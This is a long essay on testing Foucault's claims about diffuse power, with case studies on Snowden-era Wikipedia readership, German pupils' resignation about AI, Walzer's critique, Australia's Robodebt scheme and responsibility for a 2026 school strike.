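To make a claim about diffuse power refutable, a researcher can specify who will resist, how, and how much. For example, the prediction "Cameras will stop temporary workers from talking, while permanent staff will complain to the union" rules out most outcomes, including everyone carrying on as before.

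### Effects that explain their own causes

A related charge, made against Foucault by Michael Walzer among others, is functionalism, which here means explaining a practice by its useful effects without showing how those effects keep it going. The best-known example comes from *Discipline and Punish*. Critics had complained since the early nineteenth century that prisons produce repeat offenders. Foucault asked what this failure was useful for, and answered that prisons produce a recognisable class of delinquents whom the police can watch and use as informers.

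That may well be a consequence of prisons, but it does not follow that prisons survived because of it. Governments may have kept them because the buildings were already there, because voters wanted offenders to suffer, or because nobody could agree on a replacement.

In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Jon Elster listed the conditions for a functional explanation. The practice must have an effect that benefits some group. The people who carry out the practice must not intend the effect, and the group must not recognise that the practice produces the benefit. The effect must also sustain the practice through causal feedback that passes through the group. A historian explaining prisons this way would have to show that informers made the police more successful, that this success protected the prisons, and that prisons were less likely to survive where the police gained less. If police chiefs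 noticed the advantage and lobbied for prisons, the explanation would be an ordinary one about people's intentions, and the power would have a holder.

Brenner argues that functionalism is built into Foucault's theory. Foucault used the word *dispositif*, or apparatus, for a mix of buildings, laws, scientific statements and administrative measures that together meet an "urgent need". Older functionalist sociologists thought every society needs stability, but the needs Foucault describes change from one period to another and arise from haphazard conflicts, so Brenner adopts the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's phrase "new functionalism". If power consists of what the parts do for the system, regardless of what the people involved want or experience, resistance can appear only as a malfunction. Brenner thinks this is why Foucault insisted that resistance accompanies all power but hardly examined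 it in his histories.

### Plans and what people did with them

Historians had a more practical complaint. In *L'impossible prison* (1980), a collection edited by Michelle Perrot, the historian Jacques Léonard argued that Foucault exaggerated how orderly French society became in the early nineteenth century and underrated old habits and muddle. Much of Foucault's evidence consists of rules and designs. Oppenheim's workshop rule about five-minute absences shows that an employer wanted punctual workers. Wage books full of fines would show that he enforced it, and a fall in fines might show that it worked.

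Foucault replied in the same volume that he had not set out to describe daily life in prisons. He argued that plans are also part of reality because they guide what people build and how they judge behaviour, even when things turn out differently. This is a fair defence of a history of what reformers intended, but it does not support the stronger claim that their institutions produced the kind of person they had in mind. Critics of AI make the same mistake when they treat a patent or a sales brochure as evidence of what a system does. A company may advertise software that detects bored employees even if the software cannot detect them.

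The British sociologist Anthony Giddens objected in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that Foucault treats the people in his histories as bodies to be disciplined, rather than as agents who know a good deal about what they are doing. He also pointed out that pupils and factory workers, unlike prisoners, go home at the end of the day. Agency affects what a researcher should expect to observe. A pupil who sits still in a mathematics lesson may be obeying, or may want to learn mathematics. A researcher could test these explanations by watching whether the pupil keeps working after the teacher leaves the room.

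### Judging a framework by its hypotheses

A defender of Foucault can accept much of this and reply that nobody tests a framework directly. "Look for an infection" is only advice, but it led doctors to specific claims that could have turned out false, such as that people who drank from a particular pump would catch cholera. On this view, Foucault's framework is as good as the hypotheses researchers get from it.

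The reply is sound if two conditions hold. Failed hypotheses must count against the framework, because otherwise successful ones give it little support. Successful hypotheses must also differ from what Foucault's rivals would have predicted if they are to support his account over theirs.

The Panopticon suggests a hypothesis that people who learn they may be watched change what they do, even if nobody punishes them. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) investigated whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia.

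Penney started from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He matched the terrorism keywords with 48 articles in the English Wikipedia, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Between January 2012 and August 2014 these articles had 81 million views. Penney then fitted one straight line to the monthly totals before the disclosures and another to the totals after them:

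views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the monthly growth before June 2013. "After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so b₂ is the sudden change in level. The last coefficient, b₃, is the change in monthly growth.

With all 48 articles included, views immediately fell by over 30%, and the trend did not change significantly. But the article on Hamas had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without it, views immediately fell by 693,617, or just under 25%, and monthly growth of 41,421 views became a monthly decline of 26,092. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out one article, though there was a good reason to leave it out.

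Penney compared the fall with what happened to other articles:

| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | just under 25% | Yes |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Allowing for the general fall of 15% leaves about 10 percentage points that the disclosures might explain. The infrastructure articles support Penney's interpretation, but the domestic security articles are a weaker comparison. A fall of 26% is close to one of 19%, and the two don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant. Correcting for the similarity between consecutive months' figures makes the gap clearer, with falls of 25% and 7%.

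Other events could account for some of the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so part of the drop in June may have been a return to normal. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney's figures cover only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift could explain some of the later decline, but it could hardly explain a sudden drop.

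Penney later gave evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Second Salzberg Declaration*, Salzberg (2019), a statistician on the other side, objected that the 48 articles, taken one at a time, do not show a rise followed by an immediate and sustained drop, and that adding them together hid this. In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) called Salzberg's analysis flawed. Adding the articles together makes sense if each lost a few readers and chance variation hides the loss, but it misleads if a handful of popular articles account for the whole fall. Researchers could check which happened by giving every article equal weight and counting how many fell further than they usually do in June.

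It is also unclear how long any effect lasted or why it occurred. Penney reports that an earlier study of Bing searches and the anonymous browser Tor found that people's new caution soon faded. He also asked 415 people recruited online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"), which is higher than their other ratings of the topics but still below the midpoint.

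Publicity about surveillance probably did deter some readers for a time, though the size of the effect is uncertain. This gives Foucault only modest support, because the NSA is clearly a holder of power, and anyone who thinks people fear prosecution would also have predicted the fall. Penney doubts that fear of prosecution can fully explain it, since he knew of no evidence that anyone had faced prosecution for reading Wikipedia. He suggests that people also worry about being labelled deviant. A sharper test of whether people come to police themselves would be to see if they still avoid a topic after they believe the surveillance has stopped.

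### "AI resignation" in German schools

Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, researchers at the University of Osnabrück, have applied Foucault's later work to young people's feelings about AI. They present their evidence in *KI-Resignation als Zukunftsgefühl* ("AI resignation as a feeling about the future", 2025). By AI resignation they mean a sense that AI's advance is inevitable and that one can do nothing to shape one's own future or society's.

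In 2024 and 2025 the researchers held more than 20 workshops for pupils in grades 10 to 12 in Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin. Most of the pupils attended either a *Gymnasium*, the academic type of secondary school, or an urban comprehensive. The workshops taught pupils about AI, data, power and ethics, and were not meant to collect data. The researchers report no interviews or questionnaires. After the workshops, they wrote down from memory the remarks and reactions that struck them as important, then looked for patterns together.

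In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) group the results into four "contradictory pulls". Pupils enjoy their apps but feel dependent on them. One boy, for example, noticed that he was never bored any more because he opened TikTok whenever he was on the bus. They get quick answers from ChatGPT but worry that "we're all just getting dumber". They set limits on their screen time, ignore them, and blame themselves. They have ambitions, such as becoming an architect, but expect AI to do the job soon.

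These remarks are good evidence that some pupils feel this way. In the German paper, Siebold and colleagues accept that the remarks cannot show how many do, and that the workshops may have encouraged some of the answers, which is likely enough when adults come to a school to talk about AI and power. The 2026 article nevertheless calls AI resignation "a pervasive sensibility among adolescents". A national survey cited in the German paper found that 14- to 17-year-olds were worried about the world but mostly positive about their own futures.

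Some pupils did not sound resigned. They said the effects of data collection depended on their own actions, or that they could take or leave what the internet offered. Siebold and colleagues interpret this emphasis on personal responsibility as hiding the structures of power, and count it among the four aspects of AI resignation. But if both "I can't do anything" and "it's up to me" are signs of resignation, it is hard to think what a pupil who was not resigned would say.

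Siebold and colleagues (2026) make the larger claim that resignation stabilises digital capitalism, the economy built on companies that collect and exploit people's data. They argue that people who keep using systems they distrust resist the companies less and help make the industry's talk of inevitability come true. They say nobody planned this, so their explanation is functional and needs a feedback loop with at least three links. Resigned people must resist less than they otherwise would, their lack of resistance must strengthen the companies, and the companies' strength must produce more resignation.

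The article supports these links with theory and other writers' work, and offers no data on them. More workshops or interviews would not provide that data, because a pupil can explain why she gave up trying to limit her time on TikTok but cannot know whether this affected the company's profits or a vote in parliament.

There are also reasons to doubt the links. Enthusiastic customers may be worth at least as much to a company as resigned ones. Siebold and colleagues themselves warn that powerlessness can make authoritarian politics attractive, and a government that promised to restore control might well act against the technology companies. To test the first link, researchers could follow pupils for several years and see whether those who become more resigned also complain and campaign less. Better still, they could randomly assign some classes to a course on successful campaigns to regulate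 technology. Testing the other links would require evidence about companies and laws.

### A template for a testable claim

A critic making a claim about diffuse power should specify the people it covers, how power is supposed to change what they do, a comparison, and an observation that would lead the critic to give up the claim. The table lists these four parts for the claim about Wikipedia and for two of the links in the claim about resignation.

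| Part | Surveillance and reading | Resignation and resistance | Resistance and the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Readers of English Wikipedia in 2013 | Pupils aged 15 to 18 in Germany | European countries with similar technology laws at the start |
| Mechanism | Knowing about surveillance makes people avoid sensitive topics | Feeling that AI is inevitable makes pupils stop trying to influence it | Less public pressure leads to weaker rules for AI companies |
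| Comparison | Less sensitive articles that were equally in the news | Similar pupils who did not become more resigned | Countries where public pressure held steady |
| Observation that would refute it | Sensitive articles lose no more readers than the others | Pupils who become more resigned complain and campaign as much as the rest | Rules tighten just as fast where pressure has fallen |

Critics should fill in the last row before they see the results, and say how large a difference they expect. Otherwise they can count a fall of 1% as a success, or explain away a rise as resistance. They should also keep to the population they named, since a finding about German pupils does not extend to everyone who uses AI. A critic who cannot fill in the last row may still have a useful definition or a good idea about where to look, but has not yet made a claim about what AI does to people.

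## Telling one regime from another and finding who is responsible

Surveillance might deter readers equally in a democracy and in a dictatorship. A researcher who had measured the effect would still have to explain how the two regimes differ and who could stop it, which is the last of the six checks. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that Foucault could explain neither. He did so in *The Politics of Michel Foucault*, a February 1982 lecture published the following year.

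### Prisons and ordinary life

Walzer accepted much of Foucault's description. He thought Foucault was partly right that prison discipline is a more intense continuation of what goes on in ordinary places, and he recognised everyday life in the alarm clocks, timetables and inspections. About fifteen years earlier, he had written that welfare offices had a remarkable variety of ways to coerce and deter people. But he insisted that living under such rules "is not the same thing as being in prison", and he thought Foucault regularly underestimated the difference. A factory worker who cannot stand the foreman can go home in the evening, join a union or look for another job.

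Walzer thought the difference depends above all on the state. A liberal state keeps schools, asylums and prisons within limits that follow from their own purposes. Lawyers distinguish punishing people for what they have done from detaining them for what they might do, and psychiatrists distinguish mental illness from political dissent. Walzer granted that officials use this knowledge to control people, but pointed out that it also limits what they may do. Authoritarian governments override these limits, so schools indoctrinate, asylums serve as prisons and prisons become concentration camps.

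Someone who studied only techniques of power would miss the difference between regimes. A psychiatric ward that held a Soviet dissident could have had the same files, drugs and daily rounds as a ward for schizophrenic patients in Paris. The important difference was whether a doctor could safely report that an inmate was sane, and whether a judge would then release him.

Walzer complained that elections, parties and assemblies are "entirely absent" from Foucault's account of power. He cited a follower of Foucault who concluded that the Russian Revolution failed because it left disciplinary techniques as they were. Walzer replied that the Bolsheviks created a new regime, which enormously expanded those techniques.

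The same gap makes it hard to decide which resistance deserves support. Foucault criticised fellow campaigners who treated every criminal as "an innocent victim and a pure rebel", and said that ordinary people had good reason to reject this view. But he had also said his prison campaign aimed to question the moral distinction between the innocent and the guilty, rather than to win longer visits or flush toilets, so Walzer asked what the good reason could be. The prisoners whose revolts Walzer thought worth supporting did not dispute that distinction. They complained of brutality, favouritism and punishments beyond their sentences, and so in effect demanded the rule of law.

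Walzer also drew on the American factory revolts of the 1930s. Workers resisted locally, as Foucault recommended, and won collective bargaining and grievance procedures. They succeeded through solidarity, but also because a liberal and democratic state gave them some support. Walzer overstated the point when he claimed that every act of local resistance is an appeal for intervention from the centre. A tenant who persuades her landlord to remove a camera may have asked nothing of the state, though her chances still depend on whether the landlord could have her arrested for asking.

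### Foucault on the Gulag

The hardest comparison for Foucault was with the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* came out in French in 1974, and a year later Foucault wrote in *Discipline and Punish* of a "carceral archipelago" across modern society. In *Foucault's Gulag*, Plamper (2002) uses an interview to confirm that Foucault deliberately borrowed "archipelago" from Solzhenitsyn. The shared word can lead readers to think that French schools and Soviet camps differ only in degree.

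Foucault rejected that conclusion. In a passage that Walzer quotes, Foucault said he was worried by people who claimed that everyone has their own Gulag, in the local hospital or even in their heads. He refused to reduce the problem of the camps to a complaint about every kind of confinement. Walzer credited him for this, but found no principle in Foucault's work that separated the two archipelagos, and no explanation of why Western societies had stopped short of the Gulag.

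Plamper's survey of Foucault's scattered remarks on the Gulag largely supports Walzer. In January 1976 Foucault described Soviet punishment as the method of nineteenth-century bourgeois Europe taken to its worst extreme. The next year he traced the camps to the confinement of the poor and the mad before the Enlightenment, and then, in a book review, to modern massacres and colonial genocide. Plamper thinks the Gulag remained a paradox for him, partly because the public rules and legal documents he relied on reveal much less about life in a Soviet camp than about life in a French prison.

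One of Foucault's remarks points to a real distinction. He said in the 1976 interview that terror is "not the zenith of discipline, but its failure". Under Stalin, a police chief could leave a council of ministers and face execution a day later, so even the people who ran the terror feared it. Discipline works on people who can expect to be safe if they follow the rules. This distinguishes a camp under Stalin from a school by how each controls people, but it does not explain why the camp is worse. Foucault suggested that European societies had moved from terror to discipline because terror had become too expensive and dangerous, but that alone gives only rulers a reason to prefer discipline.

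Foucault's conduct showed more clearly than his theory that he did not think all regimes were alike. On 21 June 1977, while the French president was entertaining the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, Foucault hosted a counter-reception for Soviet dissidents in a small Paris theatre. He also supported a campaign to free a political prisoner from a psychiatric hospital in Leningrad.

But Walzer was criticizing Foucault's theory, and Foucault's good conduct does not answer that criticism. The hospital campaign even supports Walzer. Foucault found it paradoxical that a socialist country should use psychiatric wards against political opponents, since doctors treat illness and a political opponent is not ill. That objection relied on the limit that, according to Walzer, a liberal state enforces and an authoritarian one ignores.

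In fairness to Foucault, Walzer was writing before Foucault drew his 1984 distinction between power and domination. *Generalizing Resistance* explains that Foucault had also lectured in the late 1970s on "governmentality", the wider set of institutions, calculations and tactics from which he thought states had grown. The full lectures, published only in 2004, weaken the charge that he ignored the state, but an account of where states come from does not show which of them treat people better.

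### Does power need someone who can answer for it?

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he has orders from the bank, and has heard the bank takes orders from the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he adds. The political theorists Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes took the title of their 2008 dialogue, *Nobody to Shoot?*, from this scene. They disagree about whether anyone has power over the farmer if nobody can be held responsible for what happens to him.

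Lukes, whose idea of real interests came up in the case of Nadia, answers that power belongs only to agents, who may be individuals or organisations. They may have power without intending its effects, and may exercise it by doing nothing. If a city official could have eased a housing shortage but never noticed it, the official still had power and is responsible for the failure. But agents have power only if they could have acted otherwise, so people whose circumstances leave them no choice are powerless, even if they pass harm on to others.

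Hayward objects that this leaves out much of what makes people unfree. Poor and black residents of older American cities have had trouble finding decent homes partly because landlords discriminated, but also because many white families moved to the suburbs and took their taxes with them. Few people would blame a family for moving. The result still limited what others could do, and it could have been different, since state laws let each suburb keep its taxes for its own residents and ban blocks of flats. Hayward thinks students of power should examine any constraint that is significant, unequal, made by people and open to change, whether or not they can find a culprit.

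Her best evidence is the US Federal Housing Administration, which from the 1930s insured home loans on condition that buyers lived in racially segregated areas. Into the early 1960s it covered close to a third of new housing, and less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. The officials who made these rules had power in Lukes's sense. But the programme also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods white, and that interest outlasted the rules. So a pattern that now has no holder may have had one when it began, and a critic who looks only at today's decisions would then miss the most important one.

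Lukes worries that powerful people can use talk of structures as an excuse. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first to respond, and others blamed a failure of "the system". But a sheriff in Michigan sent help without waiting for a formal request. Lukes takes this as evidence that officials who felt bound by the rules had a choice. The evidence is only partial, because sending troops into a state without its governor's consent is a more serious step than sending food and a rescue team.

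Hayward sees the opposite danger. If critics may speak of power only when they can name someone at fault, a defender of segregated suburbs can reply that nobody is at fault, so there is nothing to change. She therefore adopts the philosopher Iris Young's idea of political responsibility, which holds that people who contribute to an unjust pattern share a duty to work together to change it, even if they deserve no blame.

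Lukes and Hayward nearly agree on this point. Lukes accepts that people who did not cause a problem, but could help to remedy it, are responsible and to that extent powerful. Their remaining dispute is partly about words. *Agency and structure* (2008), from the same journal issue, argues that both kinds of description can be true of the same world, and that the choice between them reflects whom the speaker wants to hold responsible. Hayward's own remedies, such as curbing the suburbs' control over land and taxes, need legislators and judges to carry them out. A critic can thus start from the structure, as she does, but must name some agents before proposing a remedy.

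Hayward also offers a way to rank regimes, which Walzer had found lacking in Foucault. *On power and responsibility* (Hayward, 2006) argues that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help reshape them. By this standard, a factory with a union ranks above one without, and both rank above a labour camp. The answer is less obvious for a primary school, where pupils have little say over the timetable and perhaps should not have much more.

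### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a harm can seem to come from a system when particular people chose it and kept it going. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used an automated process to claim back welfare benefits it said it had overpaid. The process used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period those records covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

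Suppose Mia earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and then lost her job. From January to June she received a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and truthfully reported no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the rate in a similar example from CPSA's *Is Robodebt targeting pensioners now?* Averaging her A$26,000 over the 26 fortnights of the tax year gives an income of A$1,000 in each.

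| January to June | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 − A$500 = A$100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,500 |

Mia owes nothing, but the calculation moves half her earnings into months when she had none. It would have been accurate if she had earned the same every fortnight. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, an expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains that many people on benefits do not have steady earnings, and that students are especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't match.

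The arithmetic led to a debt because the department asked people to explain the discrepancy and treated them as debtors if they failed to. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so Mia might have needed payslips from a job she had left years before. If she could not find them, the government could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

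In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Beach also noted many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt claim.

### What the inquiries found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes its verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The extracts in Beach's judgment show how the proposal for Cabinet came to omit the legal problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict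 with the law, which required officials to look at income fortnight by fortnight. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing stating that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that the plan needed no new legislation. It did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

The Commission found that Morrison let a misleading proposal go to Cabinet because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. It found that Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in 2016, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. According to findings reported by the Goulburn Post, a later minister, Stuart Robert, publicly cited figures on the debts' accuracy that he knew could not be right. Robert replied that he had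 worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme.

The Commission also described a diffuse sense of pressure that spread down the hierarchy. Morrison had presented himself in an interview as a "welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials knew that he wanted savings. Readers of Foucault will recognise this pattern, in which officials anticipate what their superiors want. But the pattern was made up of individual people's acts, and the Commission could establish who acted, when they did so and what they signed.

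In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published more precise findings about individuals in *Operation Myrtleford*, its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer them to prosecutors, because the law bars the use of key admissions in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The two inquiries differ in emphasis, but their conclusions are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty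 without being corrupt.

In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement. The claimants had added an allegation that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or did not care. Beach thought this would have been hard to prove against individuals, but that once it was proved, holding the Commonwealth liable would have been "smooth sailing". This fits Lukes's view that an organisation can be the agent. Awkwardly, though, taxpayers, including the scheme's victims, fund the compensation.

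Robodebt supports Walzer only in part. A liberal state broke its own law for more than four years, even though an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. But Victoria Legal Aid could argue in court that the government was recovering debts based on "predictions and speculation", and voters could elect the government that set up the Royal Commission. People under a regime without independent courts or contested elections would have had neither remedy.

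### A case with the records still closed

The strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, is harder to judge. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, describes Palantir's AI-supported targeting system, Maven, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had still not released its findings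 on 26 November. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a person overrode a warning, approved a target without checking it, or never saw the information that would have raised a doubt. Someone may still be responsible. In Australia, too, much of the evidence against officials came to light only when the Royal Commission published thousands of documents.

### Four questions for a diffuse harm

A critic who believes that power is spread across many people and practices can still ask:

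1. Who could have stopped it? The answer should include people who could have done so only by acting together, and people who did nothing. A minister could have ended Robodebt, while a clerk who refused to send Mia's letter would probably have changed little.
2. Who was warned, and when? Warnings bear on blame. The Royal Commission thought that the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017, so the case against those who continued it is stronger from then on.
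3. Who gained, or expected to? InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports that the government planned to save A$4.7 billion, but saved A$406 million at a cost of A$971 million. Actual savings cannot explain why it kept the scheme, though hope of savings may. A benefit is a lead to follow and, as with functional explanations, does not prove a cause.
4. Which institution could correct it, and can the people affected set it in motion? The Ombudsman had the authority to investigate Robodebt, but this was of limited use while an official was misleading him.

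These questions also apply when there is no scandal to uncover. Suppose 400 employers each buy the same software for screening job applications, and it marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. A woman who spent two years nursing her father applies to all of them and gets no interviews. No single employer shut her out of the labour market, since each controls only its own vacancies, and perhaps nobody intended her exclusion. But the vendor could change the default setting for every customer, and an equality regulator could demand figures on whom the software rejects. If no regulator has that authority, legislators could create one, and they count as warned once somebody has shown them the figures.

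## Using Foucault's own standard: as little domination as possible

Walzer complained that Foucault's theory gives no way to distinguish a school from a labour camp. Foucault proposed a way to do so in an interview on 20 January 1984. He said that no society can do without power relations, and that the task is to find laws, management techniques and personal ethics that let people conduct them "with as little domination as possible". Freyenhagen makes this remark the centre of his answer to the charge that Foucault criticised power without a standard.

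Freyenhagen separates five complaints that Fraser, Habermas and Taylor made:

1. Foucault seems to claim neutrality, which does not fit writings that plainly condemn.
2. He has no common measure for comparing one set of practices with another, so he cannot say which is worse.
3. If he relies on some alternative standard, he has left too few clues for readers to reconstruct it.
4. He brings evils to light, but exposing evils does not amount to having a standard.
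5. Any standard he did state would still need a philosophical foundation.

The 1984 remark is a good answer to the complaints about neutrality and hidden standards, at least for Foucault's last years. But Schubert cites Martin Saar, who thinks Foucault distinguished power from domination more as a concession to persistent interviewers than as an important part of his theory. Freyenhagen argues that Foucault used interviews to clarify his books afterwards, and that courts also accept testimony given after the event. He invites readers to find the same standard in Foucault's work as far back as the 1961 history of madness, but says he cannot show this in an article. Someone who wants to judge an AI system by this standard can leave that dispute to historians and ask whether the standard is a good one.

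### Three levels of power

In the interview, collected in *Ethics*, Foucault distinguished three levels of power. In strategic relations, people try to influence one another and their positions can change. For example, a young interviewer may at first find an older philosopher intimidating, but by the end the philosopher may find the interviewer's youth intimidating. Techniques of government are more settled ways of directing people, such as running an institution or a household. In a state of domination, one side has "blocked, frozen" the relation by economic, political or military means, leaving the other very little freedom to change it. Foucault thought techniques of government deserved close study because people often use them to establish and maintain domination.

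Foucault's example of domination is conventional marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex. Foucault still called her situation domination, because these were "only stratagems that never succeeded in reversing the situation". People can therefore be dominated even when they are able to resist, so a company that defends its software by listing the choices users still have has not ruled out domination.

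Freyenhagen contrasts this with the relation between a professor and a student, which is unequal and fairly formal because the professor gives instructions and marks the work. But the student can ignore the instructions, ask for someone else to reassess a mark, or complain. Students also evaluate the teaching, which may affect whether the professor gets a permanent post. The professor's authority is a technique of government that falls well short of domination.

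### Two dimensions

It is unclear whether Foucault thought of domination as separate from power or as an extreme form of it. His remark that a slave in chains is not in a power relation at all suggests a sharp boundary. But he also called the nineteenth-century wife's situation domination, even though she had some freedom. In 1983 he wondered whether the distinction was "something of a verbal one". Freyenhagen finds the texts inconclusive and places power and domination on a continuum because this makes Foucault's position more coherent.

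On this reading, relations differ in how much room people have to resist or act otherwise, and in how easily the roles can be reversed. Freyenhagen's examples can be arranged as follows:

| Relation | Room to resist | Reversibility of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Playful sexual encounter | Wide | The person in control now may not be next time |
| Professor and student | Complaints, reassessment, ignoring instructions | Partial, through evaluations of teaching |
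| Marriage today | Either spouse can leave | Often limited while the marriage lasts |
| Nineteenth-century marriage | A few stratagems | Practically none |
| Slave in chains | None | None |

Marriage today shows why one dimension is not enough. Leaving a marriage has become much easier, but Freyenhagen thinks the roles of men and women within it are typically still rather fixed. Patton defines domination as a stable and unequal system that the weaker side can no longer reverse. This definition deals mainly with the second dimension, how fixed the roles are.

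Under this standard, domination is an evil, and a power relation is worse the closer it comes to domination. Freyenhagen does not think Foucault would have prohibited domination absolutely. Temporarily restraining a rapist leaves him unable to resist, but it may be a lesser evil than what he would otherwise do.

The two dimensions partly answer Walzer's complaint. A pupil in a French school has more room to resist than a prisoner in a Soviet camp, and more hope of changing places with those in charge. But Freyenhagen denies that this measure applies to all periods of history. He thinks Foucault always judged from within a particular situation, and that modern people in general may share the wish to keep domination to a minimum. The standard can therefore settle disputes among people who already think domination is bad, including most participants in debates about AI.

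### When accepting a relation helps to fix it

Freyenhagen also distinguishes *states* of domination from *effects* of domination, and believes he is the first to notice this difference in Foucault's work. In a state of domination, the weaker person's beliefs hardly matter, since a chain holds whether or not the slave accepts it. An effect of domination arises when people treat a relation as fixed and thereby make it more fixed.

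Suppose the tenants of a block could challenge rent increases at a tribunal, where half of all challenges would succeed. They believe the landlord always wins, so nobody applies. The landlord raises the rent every year, and each unopposed increase makes the next one look more inevitable. The tenants' position gets worse even though the tribunal remains open to them. The resignation about AI that Siebold and colleagues described among German pupils would have a similar effect if the pupils could change more than they think.

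The two conditions call for different remedies. If the tribunal would hear the tenants fairly, telling them about it may be enough. If the landlord can evict anyone who applies, tenants who follow the same advice could lose their homes, so the law has to change first. A critic should find out which condition holds before urging people to resist.

Foucault may not have drawn the distinction this way. In the 1984 interview he used "domination effects" for a child under a teacher's arbitrary authority, where the problem seems to be what the teacher does rather than what the child believes. Freyenhagen claims only that his reading fits many of the passages, but the distinction is useful even if it isn't Foucault's.

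This standard also helps explain why Foucault wrote more about timetables and files than about chains. Freyenhagen says we do not need a philosopher to see what is wrong with chaining a slave, but people find power harder to resist when they do not notice it. He uses this to make sense of Foucault's claim that the penal reforms after the execution of Damiens increased domination. The reformers punished more people, and more reliably. They tried to change offenders' characters as well as their conduct, and the control became less visible.

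Freyenhagen concedes in a note that people in modern states may also be less exposed to arbitrary interference, because the law protects them better than it protected the subjects of absolute monarchs. So it is hard to say whether domination went up or down. Minimizing domination requires adding it up across people, and Foucault never said how to weigh the light supervision of many prisoners against executioners tearing one man apart in public.

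### An evil without an ideal

Fraser and Taylor looked for a positive value behind Foucault's criticism, such as a new idea of freedom. Freyenhagen answers that a standard can be negative. He defends metaethical negativism, the view that something bad can, at least sometimes, give people sufficient reason to avoid it without any appeal to something good. For example, a person with a toothache has a reason to see a dentist even without a theory of perfect health.

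A critic who calls a relation domination likewise need only describe how it could be less blocked, not how it could be completely free.

Freyenhagen also rejects the demand for a foundation. He argues that the critics assumed an answer to the disputed question of what philosophy can and must justify. In his view, people justify claims against a background of shared rules about what counts as a reason, and Foucault was examining that background. Freyenhagen draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that some certainties are neither justified nor unjustified.

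Foucault also declined to supply a foundation because he did not want to tell people what to do. Setting himself up as an authority would have added to the kind of power he criticised. He wanted his books to change how readers experienced their situation. When some prison officers and social workers told him that *Discipline and Punish* was paralysing and stopped them from carrying on with their work, he took this as proof that the book had succeeded.

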